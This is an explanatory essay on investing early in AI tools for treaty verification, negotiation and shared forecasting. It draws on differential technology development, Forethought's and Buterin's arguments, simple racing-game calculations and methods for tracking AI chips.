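# Investing early in AI tools that help states and developers coordinate

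## What it means to develop coordination tools first

A coordination tool is an AI application that helps parties reach, verify or keep an agreement. The parties may be states, AI developers or both. In writing on AI risk, they usually agree to some form of restraint, such as developing AI slowly enough that everyone has good reason to think it safe. Such an agreement is hard to reach and even harder to keep, because each party fears that the others will secretly push ahead. Some writers therefore want funders and developers to build the tools before AI creates the dangers that the agreement is meant to contain.

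A coordination tool is early if it is in use before the danger it is meant to address arises. For example, inspectors might be using a system for checking a treaty on some class of AI model a year before those models exist. Even a good system would be late if it came a year after them.

The idea that the order of inventions matters is much older than AI. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the Mohists, a school in Warring States China that developed and spread knowledge of siege defence, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. He also gives the example of vaccines, which nothing in the science required to come after long sea voyages. Had they come before, the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics and a great many lives would have been saved.

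### Differential technology development

The modern name for the strategy is differential technology development: trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangerous ones they answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, introduced it under the slightly longer name "differential technological development". (Some later accounts, Sandberg's among them, credit Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but the 2002 paper already has both the name and the idea.)

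Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may work even if enforcement is imperfect, but a single breach of a ban on nanobots that copy themselves in the natural environment could be fatal. He argued that people can still affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He thought policy should therefore slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In nanotechnology that meant deploying defences before offensive capabilities spread to many powers, and in biotechnology it meant promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons.

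In the same passage, Bostrom singled out information technology and surveillance as worth promoting against a broad range of threats, because they can make people collectively smarter and regulation easier to enforce. Today's case for coordination tools is similar. He also counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period in nanotechnology. In the case for coordination tools, advanced AI is instead the danger, and narrower AI applications are the protection that should come first.

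Even if a technology is bound to arrive, its effects depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and funders can alter all of these. Bostrom's 2014 book, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum summary *Differential technological development*, addresses the objection that steering is futile because somebody will build whatever can be built. For the sake of argument, he accepts the premise, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

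Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, took the idea from the small literature on existential risk and turned it into advice for research funders, regulators and companies. Their model case was climate policy, where governments advanced low-emission technologies to limit the damage from existing ones. Sandberg, a co-author, describes in his own chapter how this worked for solar power. The price of a solar module falls by about 20% each time cumulative shipments double, so sustained support while solar could not yet compete made it competitive sooner.

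According to the preprint, the strategy requires that someone can foresee what a technology will do and that someone can change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible. They offered the strategy as one source of policy options and did not claim that it replaces broader governance. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science and Public Policy* in July 2024 under a new title, *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

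When they announced the preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology. Sandberg's examples include the permissive action link, a coded lock from the 1960s that guards against the misuse of nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies reduce the harm a dangerous technology does without changing it, as seat belts do in cars. Substitute technologies provide the same benefit at less risk. The standard example is clean energy in place of fossil fuels.

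The coded lock is a cautionary example for funders of protective technology. The military resented the locks, implementation lagged for many years after they became mandatory, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. AI tools could also face an adoption lag between when AI can do a task and when institutions trust and use it for that task.

Some coordination tools fit the three kinds better than others. Sandberg counts "trustworthy verification methods" as safety technologies, because they monitor whether people are complying with limits on the dangerous technology. A system that helps two governments negotiate is harder to place, because it changes what people decide about AI models rather than the models themselves or the damage they could do. It would count under a definition of technology broad enough to cover methods and the design of institutions, which Sandbrink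 and colleagues saw merit in. Sandberg expects the strategy to work best where the protective technology acts directly on the problem, and less well where its effects run through several steps, because funders then find it harder to judge in advance whether the technology will do good. A negotiation tool reduces danger only if it works, the parties trust it, it leads to a better agreement, and they keep that agreement.

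d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, is a related programme that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, launched in a long essay of late 2023, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restated its aim as building technologies that shift the balance from attack towards defence, on the condition that they do not hand more power to central authorities.

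### Three families of coordination tool

A verification tool gives one party evidence that another is keeping an agreement. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes cases where every decision-maker would accept an agreement if they could trust the others to follow it, but they lack that trust. Better monitoring helps, but a developer that opens its data centres to a rival's inspectors may give away trade secrets. Forethought suggests that an AI system could act as an arms inspector that both sides trust not to leak. Such a confidential auditor would inspect secret data and reveal only the answers to agreed questions.

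A negotiation tool bargains on behalf of one party or searches for terms as a neutral mediator. Forethought notes that human negotiators often miss the best deal available, especially when time is short, there are many parties, or they can't exchange information openly. An AI system could search many possible agreements and estimate what different coalitions would think of each. It could also take each party's private limits into account without revealing them to the others.

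A shared-epistemics tool, such as an AI forecaster or fact-checker, helps parties reach the same well-founded view of the facts. Two governments that disagree about whether a kind of AI system is dangerous will struggle to agree on limits for it, however good their inspectors and mediators are.

Forethought instead classes forecasting and fact-checking as "epistemic applications", separate from the "coordination-enabling applications" that include negotiation and treaty verification. It has kept this division since. Its page for the author Oly Sourbut lists a December 2025 design sketch on collective epistemics, and it covers coordination technology in a separate piece. Forethought's claims about "coordination tech" therefore may not cover forecasting. The two families are still worth considering together when the question is how rivals come to restrain themselves. According to Forethought,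 a forecasting system with a strong record could align the expectations of different parties, and reliable fact-checking could prevent coordination failures caused by misplaced trust.

### The problem in numbers

A small game shows what the tools would have to change. Two sides, which could be states or developers, each choose between restraint and racing, and neither is sure what the other will do. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one side, and the other side's payoffs mirror them.

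| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This side races | 3 | 2 |

Both sides do best when both hold back. A side that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), while a side that expects the other to race does better by racing (2 rather than 0). This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too.

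How confident is enough? Let *p* be the probability that this side gives to the other's restraint. The expected payoffs are

- from restraining: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- from racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above two thirds. At even odds, restraining is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5, so even a side that prefers joint restraint to every other outcome races. If the other side reasons the same way, both end with 2 instead of the 4 they could have had, though neither has behaved aggressively or made a mistake.

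Evidence can change this result. Suppose a verification tool gives a clean report 90% of the time when the other side is restraining and 20% of the time when it is secretly racing. A side that starts at even odds and receives a clean report should raise its estimate that the other side is restraining to 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, and restrain too. With a less accurate tool, whose rates are 60% and 40%, a clean report would raise the estimate only to 60% and would not change the side's choice.

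The two sides' initial suspicion matters as much as the tool's quality. If one side at first sees only a one-in-four chance that the other is showing restraint, a clean report will reassure it only if such a report is more than six times as likely under restraint as under racing. The better of the two tools has a ratio of 4.5, so it can reassure two wary parties but would fail between two hostile ones. Both sides also need the evidence because each one's choice depends on what it expects of the other, and monitoring by one side alone is a different case.

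The payoff for racing alone might be 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would gain a lasting military or commercial lead. If the other payoffs stay the same, racing is better both when the other side restrains itself (5 against 4) and when it races (2 against 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to joint racing. The expected payoff from racing is now 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, and the expected payoff from restraint, 4*p*, exceeds it only if *p* is greater than 2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, racing remains the better choice however confident a side is that the other will restrain itself.

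Detection has to bring a penalty. Let *d* be the chance that a side racing alone is caught, and *F* the size of the penalty on the same scale as the payoffs. Racing alone is then worth 5 − *dF* on average, and this falls below the 4 from joint restraint only when

*dF* > 1.

The tool must catch more than half of all violations if the penalty is 2, but only more than a tenth if it is 10. With no penalty, even perfect detection changes nothing. If the tool also accuses an innocent side with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*d* − *f*)*F* > 1, because a side that complies now risks the same penalty. A tool that catches 30% of violators but also accuses 25% of those who comply would fail even with a penalty of 10.

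The penalty could be the end of the other side's restraint rather than a fine. Suppose the sides play repeatedly, and a side that catches a violation responds by racing for one round, so that both race before the agreement resumes. The violator gets 2 in that round instead of 4, a penalty of 2, so detection must succeed more than half the time (if later rounds count as much as earlier ones). A verification tool can therefore matter even when no court or international body can enforce the agreement, if the parties expect to keep dealing with each other.

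Meeting the condition only turns the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game, in which each side's choice again depends on its confidence that the other will restrain. If the penalty falls only on a side that races while the other restrains, restraint is the better choice when *p* is above 2/(1 + *dF*). That threshold is about 91% for *dF* = 1.2, two thirds for *dF* = 2 (the same as in the original game), and one half for *dF* = 3. An agreement backed by a tool that only just deters cheating can therefore collapse if either side comes to doubt the other even slightly.

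Verification tools supply the evidence that changes *p* and the detection rate *d*. The game also makes the large assumption that the sides have already agreed on what restraint consists of and what penalty follows a breach. Negotiation tools help the sides reach that agreement. Bostrom warned in 2002 that strategic bargaining could make it infeasible to bring every irresponsible party into a treaty, even if all would be better off if everyone joined.

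Shared-epistemics tools affect the payoffs each side perceives. A government may value racing alone at 5 because it thinks it could control whatever it builds. A forecast of serious accidents that it trusts might lower that value to 3, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without any inspector. A forecast could also raise the value if it showed a larger prize than the government had expected.

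The real situation has more than two sides, unequal payoffs and many degrees of restraint, and nobody knows whether it is more like the assurance game or the prisoner's dilemma. This uncertainty matters to a funder because a tool that provides evidence of compliance would nearly solve the assurance game, but would help little in the prisoner's dilemma unless somebody is able and willing to penalize violators.

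### The decision

A foundation, government research agency or AI developer with spare money, staff or computing power can put some of it into coordination tools now, wait until general progress in AI makes the tools cheap, or support something else. The choice depends first on whether the market would supply the same tools at nearly the same date, in which case early investment would achieve little. It then depends on how ready the tools are, which varies a good deal between verification, negotiation and forecasting.

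After readiness, the next question is timing. An investment produces a counterfactual speed-up, which is how much earlier a tool arrives than it would have without the investment. The speed-up must be large enough that, even after the adoption lag, the tool is in use before the danger arrives. A tool that arrives in time may still do harm if only some states or developers have it, or if it helps cartels as much as it helps treaties. For that reason, Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* concentrates on defence-favoured versions, which help broad, open cooperation more than they help cartels, plotters or aggressors. Choosing which versions to fund and how to speed them up comes last because it depends on all of these considerations.

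## The arguments for early investment and the objections to them

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt's March 2025 Forethought essay on AI tools makes one of the most detailed cases for early investment. The premises below lay out their argument as applied to coordination tools.

1. Coordination failure is a main obstacle to developing AI safely. Local incentives can keep groups from outcomes that would benefit all of them, which may make it extremely difficult to go slowly enough.
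2. AI applications can make coordination easier.
3. Markets leave gaps. They will produce most valuable applications eventually, but later than a determined funder could.
4. Small speed-ups can matter a great deal, because during rapid progress they can put a protective capability ahead of the dangerous one it answers.
5. A single funder or developer can speed up a useful application alone, whereas slowing down a dangerous one may take consensus.

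Forethought concludes that many more people should work on such applications. It suggests that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk (threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) should make this a focus now, and that the share could easily exceed half by the time the applications are having large effects. Both figures cover every application in the essay, including automated AI safety research, information security, screening for dangerous pathogens and AI for philosophy. The essay gives no separate figure for coordination tools, so a foundation could accept the 30% figure and still spend almost nothing on verification or negotiation.

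The essay also gives reasons why this work might be better than the alternatives. Building applications lets a person direct much more machine labour than doing technical safety research directly. It also has room for many people at once, unlike political work, where people compete for a few positions of influence. Another reason is that few people had explored the area by March 2025, though this reason weakens as more people take the essay's advice.

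### Buterin's route through defence and decentralisation

Buterin recommends some of the same tools, but his original essay, *My techno-optimism* (2023), starts from the balance between attack and defence rather than a race between AI developers. He argues that where defence is easy, conflict kills fewer people and wastes less wealth, and open and free government has a better chance. Switzerland devolves much of its power to its cantons, and he credits its survival partly to its mountains. The anarchist societies of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia, kept their independence for a similar reason, while the open Eurasian steppe produced the opposite kind of politics.

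Technology can make defence easier, somewhat as mountains do. The faster people can make vaccines, the less reason governments have to pursue individuals who spread a disease. Better tools for telling truth from misinformation give people less reason to fight over censorship. In 2025 Buterin linked the two halves of his programme more strongly, arguing that decentralised and democratic politics thrives when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a period of general conflict that ends in rule by the strongest. He also warned that central control is a poor substitute for defence, since the centre is often a source of risk itself.

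He discusses collaboration tools under what he calls info defence, which deals with cases such as misleading posts, where it is harder for reasonable people to agree who the attacker is than in cyber defence cases such as theft from a digital wallet. One of his examples is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on Twitter (now X), which favours notes that users across the political spectrum approve over notes that are merely popular. Another system, pol.is, uses a similar algorithm to find points on which opposed groups agree.

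In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin admitted that it was a stretch to call consensus tools like pol.is defensive, and suggested "democracy acceleration" as a more accurate name. By 2025 he saw a closer connection between these tools and defence. Very similar ideas lie behind tools for hostile and cooperative settings, and prediction markets (in which people bet on future events) are useful in both. Communities can also use collaboration tools to organise funding for every other kind of defence.

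This argument most directly supports shared-epistemics tools. It supports treaty verification less clearly, because an inspection system that answers to two governments or an international body could concentrate the power that Buterin wants to spread.

His historical evidence supports deliberate effort better than it supports early effort. Smog, acid rain and the damage to the ozone layer all eased because people made a deliberate effort, and he concludes that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next can fix. But in each case the damage came first and the repair took decades, so these cases give little reason to expect success against a danger that allows no second attempt.

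### The short-timelines critique and Buterin's concession

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. If strong AI were half a century away, people could concentrate on building these good things. But if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) is only three years away, and superintelligence three years after that, building the good things faster is not enough. Somebody must also slow down the bad ones, through regulation that may upset powerful people. Buterin acknowledged that his first essay had proposed no particular way to do that.

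He accepts much of the objection. He would begin with legal liability for AI's users, the companies that offer it as a service, and its developers. He likes liability because it doesn't tie the law to current technology. SB-1047, a Californian bill, applied mainly to models that cost over $100 million to train, and he pointed out that DeepSeek v3, a recent leading model, had cost only $6 million. But liability does not cover militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI.

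If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, using controls in industrial AI hardware. He describes both liability and the hardware controls as temporary stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. People must therefore use the time gained by a pause to prepare lasting defences.

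The concession makes coordination tools more central to the argument. Buterin wants limits that bind everyone equally, and he thinks it would be risky for one country to race ahead and then force terms on the others. A worldwide pause on equal terms needs an agreement about when to trigger it and a way for rivals to check one another's hardware. Verification tools would then be part of slowing down, while vaccines or better ventilation would only be ways to use the time gained. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for tools that make a pause possible, if they can be ready soon enough.

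Buterin expects somewhat more time than the objection assumes. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario of very fast AI progress, he wrote that his timelines ran beyond 2027 and that his arguments were stronger if timelines were longer. He raised the possibility that people are repeating a mistake from the early days of calculators, when machines quickly took over one important kind of thinking and the rest did not follow. Someone who finds that comparison unpersuasive should put less weight on slow-maturing defences than he does.

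### Is coordination the obstacle?

A race between AI developers may not be a coordination failure. Some developers may push ahead because they think a catastrophe is unlikely, or because they care a great deal about what AI could do for medicine and prosperity. These developers would race even if they could trust their rivals' promises.

Even people who agree on the size of the risk can disagree about what to do. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin lowered his estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, from about 10% to 8 or 9%. The host, Rob Wiblin, had a similar estimate and called it almost the most inconvenient one to hold. He argued that the benefits of fast progress would far outweigh a risk of one in a thousand, and that the present path would be crazy if the risk were one in two. He found the right choice unclear between 1% and 10%.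 A good forecasting system could narrow disagreements about the probability, but it could not settle how much risk is worth taking for a given benefit.

A different view is that the parties do fear catastrophe but lack the incentives to cooperate, not the tools. This would be wrong in an assurance game, where good evidence that others are complying can be enough to secure cooperation. It would be largely right in a prisoner's dilemma, where such evidence does little without a penalty for cheating, and software cannot make a government willing to impose one. Governments that badly wanted restraint could also start with the inspectors and diplomats they already have. A funder who holds this view would try to change what leaders want, through public pressure or law, and leave the tools for later. Supporters can answer that the tools also change incentives, through better detection and more sober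 forecasts, but that would not be enough to persuade leaders who still preferred winning a dangerous race to sharing a safe outcome.

Which game describes AI better depends on the payoffs, and an article in Time explains why they may differ from those in a classic arms race. In a classic arms race, one side could at least in theory get ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, which can make rushing the losing move. The article lists several factors that would decide this, including how much a slower pace improves safety, how much one party's safety work protects the others, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster.

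Buterin gave a reason to fear that second place could be a disaster. He told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. For example, if one side starts with a capability of 1.1, the other starts with 1.0, and both double every year, the leader stays 10% ahead. If instead each side's percentage growth rate is proportional to its own capability, the leader will have reached about 9.2 by the time the other side reaches 5, a lead of more than 80%. Faster-than-exponential growth makes racing more tempting, while a greater danger of losing control makes it less so. More capable AI could bring both, so we cannot assume that incentives will shift towards restraint on their own.

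### Would better coordination make people safer?

AI might help rivals coordinate and still leave the world no safer. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) collects cases in which well-informed people disagree about whether a technology is protective. Many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which looked defensive, would make a country more likely to strike first because it would have less to fear from retaliation. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack and hit back are meant to deter attacks, though they look offensive. When Nielsen discussed such examples with people, many denied that there was any ambiguity, but some thought a given technology was obviously defensive and others thought it was obviously offensive.

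Nielsen's doubts apply to verification tools because they are a kind of surveillance. Bostrom had counted surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default, though he leaves open the possibility of a design that provably does good. A system used to reassure a rival about the contents of a data centre might also reveal what the rival could steal or bomb.

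Forethought acknowledges that coordination tools could do harm. Some could help a small group gain and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could make threats credible and so set off a race to extort others. They could also lock humanity into choices before it is wise enough to make them well.

Nielsen does not conclude that funders should stop trying, but he wants independent evaluators from varied backgrounds to reassess regularly whether a line of work is still protective. He also describes the temptation to give up on long-range foresight and respond only to imminent or well-understood problems. Giving in to it would avoid some bad investments but rule out most early ones, because the earlier a funder moves, the less anyone knows about how people will use the tool. Reassessment helps only if the funder can still change course, for example because it releases money in stages.

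There is also a political objection that differential technology development shifts power towards the people who build and understand technology, because it assumes, in Nielsen's words, "that the cure for technology is more technology". An AI mediator between two governments would shift power to its developers if they were the only ones who could tell whether it had treated both sides fairly.

### Would the market build the tools anyway?

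Markets sometimes supply safety very well. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed in its first year, the Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer jets. He calls this feedback a safety loop. It is strongest when a danger harms customers immediately and visibly, and weak when the harm falls on third parties or on everyone a little, takes a long time to appear, or is hard to measure. Safety that protects everyone is partly a public good, meaning people benefit whether or not they pay for it, so markets tend to supply too little.

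An agreement to develop AI cautiously would be a public good, since it would protect people even in countries that contributed nothing. But some tools that would help with such an agreement also have ordinary customers. A company might pay for a negotiation tool that helps it close a merger, and politicians and investors have obvious uses for better forecasts. The customers for a system that checks limits on AI training are states and developers, most of which have not yet agreed to such limits. The market gap is therefore likely to be widest for verification tools and narrower for negotiation and forecasting tools, although the versions that companies buy may not suit a treaty.

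Forethought gives rough estimates of how much sooner outside investment might make an application available. For the most profitable or fashionable applications, the gain might be only weeks or a few months. For applications that offer weaker rewards, are harder to envision or face other obstacles, it might be many months or even years. Forethought finds it hard to imagine a gain of decades. These are judgements about broad classes of application, and the essay gives no estimate for any particular coordination tool.

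When the market leaves a gap, other institutions may not fill it well. Nielsen observes that societies dealt with threats such as acid rain and the ozone hole largely by building special mechanisms outside the market, often hybrids of government action and open collaboration. Buterin thinks that protective technology needs public-goods funding because an open system without a central owner has fewer ways to earn money. Yet his own field has struggled to distribute such funding. Quadratic funding, a scheme that adds matching money to small donations and favours projects with many donors, tended to become a popularity contest. Visible applications won support while the background software they depended on got none. Another scheme used a smaller group of expert judges, and personal ties to them mattered more.

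This is somewhat circular, because better coordination would itself help people pay for public goods. Nielsen includes mechanisms for collective action among the protective technologies people could work on now. One is the dominant assurance contract, in which people pledge money to a shared project and get it back with a bonus if too few others join.

Even where a gap exists today, it may close before an investment has much effect. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes three ways this could happen. Market forces may already have taken the best opportunities. A funder's work may displace work that companies would otherwise have done, so progress returns to its old path once the funding stops. Or AI may later become good enough to reproduce the whole investment at trivial cost.

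Forethought replies that these effects may be slow. If the market takes a year or two to adjust, a tool funded early could still arrive in time to help at a crucial moment. Funders can also choose applications that earn little in the market, or work that AI will automate slowly because it depends on human participation. For coordination tools, this suggests trials with diplomats and inspectors, since cheaper software alone will not give officials experience with a tool or reasons to trust it. An early success might also attract companies to the field, and the funder could then leave, having helped the market start sooner.

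A related worry is that fast-changing technology could make early work obsolete. Deep learning did this to earlier automated translation tools, and the same could happen to a negotiation system tailored to one AI model. Forethought suggests aiming for benefits in the near future, which are easier to predict, or investing in things that outlast a model, such as high-quality datasets. It also accepts that some current work will soon be obsolete, and that people may do better to spend their time on something else if they can wait and have a job done cheaply later. Waiting is reasonable for a polished product that nobody needs yet, but riskier for work with a long lead time, such as agreeing with a rival on how to test an inspection system.

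### Can a small speed-up change the outcome?

Forethought gives two reasons why a few months could matter. First, when AI is advancing quickly, systems a few months apart can differ greatly in ability, so an institution that keeps up with the frontier may have much better tools than one that lags behind. Second, a small boost can bring a protective capability into use before the danger it guards against arrives.

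If early investment brings a tool forward by three months, the tool will arrive before the danger instead of after it only if it would otherwise have been less than three months late. If it would have arrived first anyway, the extra months were not needed for this purpose. A funder is therefore betting that two events with uncertain dates will fall close together. The bet is more attractive if reducing the delay helps even when the tool still arrives after the danger, as it would if the danger grew gradually and rivals could still agree on limits after it had appeared.

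The replies to the objections are in tension here. Aiming for near-term benefits guards against obsolescence, but a short-lived advantage is most useful if it coincides with a crisis. Forethought also allows that an early gain could persist and compound. For example, a first inspection trial might produce data and trained staff that make the next one easier. A funder who cannot predict when a crisis will come has reason to prefer gains that last, even if they are smaller at first.

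Some people worry that accelerating any AI application also shortens the time until AI transforms the world, leaving less time to prepare. Forethought considers this a minor concern for negotiation tools, which are peripheral to AI research. Work on them might speed up AI progress by adding to general excitement and investment, but it would also slow progress by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Automated research is different because methods that automate one field may help automate others. In that case, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the application earlier against the loss of time to prepare.

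Suppose, for illustration, that each extra year before advanced AI arrives lowers the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, or about a tenth of a point per week. A tool that lowers that chance by half a point is then worth building if it brings advanced AI forward by less than about five weeks. A tool for scheduling inspections would pass this test easily. A forecasting system might need more scrutiny, because a developer could use the same predictive ability to choose its next experiments.

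### Building alone and slowing down together

Forethought prefers speeding up protective applications to slowing down risky ones, though it wants some work on both. It considers slowing down less promising and less neglected. Technology advances if anyone makes a breakthrough, so if one developer or investor is discouraged, another may simply take their place. Trying to slow a technology down is also somewhat adversarial, because many people sincerely want it and delay has real downsides, whereas almost everyone can support a beneficial application.

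The reception of Buterin's first essay slightly supports this last claim. 80,000 Hours noted that it won praise both from people who wanted to speed up AI and from people who were frightened of it, who otherwise disagreed. But delay may have more support than the argument suggests. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin reported nine small social-media polls that asked people to choose between delaying highly advanced AI by a decade and letting a single group monopolize it with a ten-year lead. A majority chose delay in every poll. However, the respondents were not a representative sample, and the polls did not offer unrestricted development as an option.

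Slowing a technology does not always need consensus either. Nielsen compares a ban to the locks on a house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He thinks public opposition plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive, without a direct ban. His other example, which is closer to AI, is ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States pressed for limits on the company's sales to China, and Nielsen thinks replicating ASML's technology might take well over a decade. One government and one supplier were therefore able to slow China down without its consent.

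Pressuring a rival with export controls may work against an agreement. Buterin objects that such controls rest on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other. In an assurance game, a country that faces them may become less confident that its rival wants joint restraint. A funder comparing speeding up with slowing down should therefore distinguish limits that rivals accept together, which coordination tools could help them check, from limits that one side imposes.

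The claim that speeding up needs no consensus is also weaker for coordination tools than for most other applications. A developer can build an automated inspector alone, but the inspector is useless until a rival lets it in, and both sides must believe that it neither leaks secrets nor hides violations. A neutral mediator needs the consent of every party. One government can use an AI forecaster to improve its own decisions, but the forecaster will align two governments' expectations only if both trust it. A single funder can therefore pay for research, prototypes and trials, but rivals will decide together whether the results are used. Involving them in the design would slow the work somewhat but make adoption more likely.

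### What evidence would bear on each premise

All five premises are largely empirical, though the first also involves a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The 30% figure is a stronger claim, because it depends on how this work compares with everything else that people concerned about existential risk could do.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
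|---|---|---|
| Coordination failure is a main obstacle | Leaders accept limits in principle, and talks break down over how to check them | Leaders reject limits even when offered full verification, or deny that the risk is serious |
| AI can make coordination easier | In trials, parties with AI help reach and keep agreements that similar parties miss | Tools fail once a party tries to cheat, or help plotters as much as honest partners |
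| Markets leave gaps | AI models can already do a task, but no company offers a trustworthy tool for it | Companies release suitable tools soon after the models allow it, without outside funding |
| Small speed-ups can reverse the order | Careful forecasts put the tool and the danger within months of each other | The dates lie years apart, or adoption takes far longer than any likely speed-up |
| One party can speed up a tool alone | Rivals adopt a tool that one side or an outside funder built | Rivals reject tools that they did not help to design |

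A funder can check the market premise first, and fairly cheaply, by finding out which companies are building a given tool, who pays them and whether a rival government could rely on the result. Trials can test whether AI helps people coordinate, provided some participants have a real incentive to cheat. It is harder to learn what leaders want, because a government that intends to race still has reason to say it would accept verified limits. An action that requires some sacrifice, such as opening a data centre to a pilot inspection, would be better evidence than a statement.

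## Verification tools: how they work and how ready they are

A government that signs an agreement on AI development will want to know where the other side's AI chips are, what those chips are computing, and what the resulting models can do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, build their survey of methods around three matching goals. Verifiers should be able to locate the chips, confirm that nobody is using known chips for a large training run, and confirm that tests of a model are genuine. (Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers many times over, while inference runs the finished model. An agreement could restrict training and leave inference alone.)

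Scher and Thiergart assume that the state being checked spends billions on AI and might spend billions more on evading the checks. They want verification and enforcement to make cheating far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. Most of the methods they review need years of research before they could work against such a state. But they also found that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. An inspector who can enter a data centre, count the chips and leave a camera behind has less need for chips that can prove their location. The obstacle then is getting governments to let inspectors in.

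*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, divides the job differently, into checking that what a party declares is true and checking that it has left nothing out. A method that does the first task very well can be useless for the second.

Much of the verification work has little to do with AI. People count chips, cameras monitor them, and cryptographic hardware signs statements. AI helps read large numbers of documents and recognise patterns in power use, but only the confidential auditor depends on an AI system's judgement. Funders therefore probably can't rely on better AI models alone to deliver verification.

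### Finding and counting the chips

The simplest system is a register in which each owner reports how many AI chips it has and where, and inspectors check a random sample in person. Scher and Thiergart think a register could be running in less than a year. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, and inspectors could follow each chip from there. Older chips are harder because millions are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally.

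Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how inspectors can be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet and test whether the equipment works.

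Inspectors could also have chips sent to them instead of visiting data centres. Under a random return request, an owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship a particular chip to a nearby embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 chips found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a million chips would need roughly 4,500 replacements a year, and a few hundred return requests would add little to that number.

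How many chips must an inspector check? Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the chips on a register break the rules and an inspector checks 300 at random with a perfect test. The chance of missing every violation is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The number of checks an inspector needs barely depends on the size of the register, so 300 checks work as well for a million chips as for 100,000. The number rises sharply as violations get rarer. If only one chip in a thousand breaks the rules, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same result.

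This calculation assumes that there are no undeclared sites. If the cheat moves half of the offending chips to an undeclared site, the share of registered chips that are offending falls to about 0.5%, and the chance of catching one falls to 78%. If the cheat moves them all, the chance is zero, however many registered chips the inspector checks.

A test that misses half of all violations also lowers the chance of detection, again to 78% if the misses are independent. But a good set of dummy servers may defeat the test every time. If there is a 60% chance that the trick works on every chip, the chance of detection can't exceed 40%, however large the sample.

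False alarms can weaken deterrence. Suppose the test catches every violation but also wrongly flags 1% of honest chips. Then 300 checks on an entirely honest register will produce about three alarms on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. On the register with 1% offenders, that chance is 99.8%. So if a single alarm counts as proof of guilt, a cheat is less than five percentage points more likely to be accused than an honest party. In the racing game, the penalty would then have to be above 21 to deter cheating, on a scale where joint restraint is worth 4. Inspectors therefore need a second, independent test for chips that fail the first.

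Nuclear arms control shows that undeclared sites are a real problem. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how an early system for checking that states were not building nuclear weapons concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The weapons programmes involved were exposed by other means or abandoned before any produced a weapon. The strongest later systems have had no known major failure, but they have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating.

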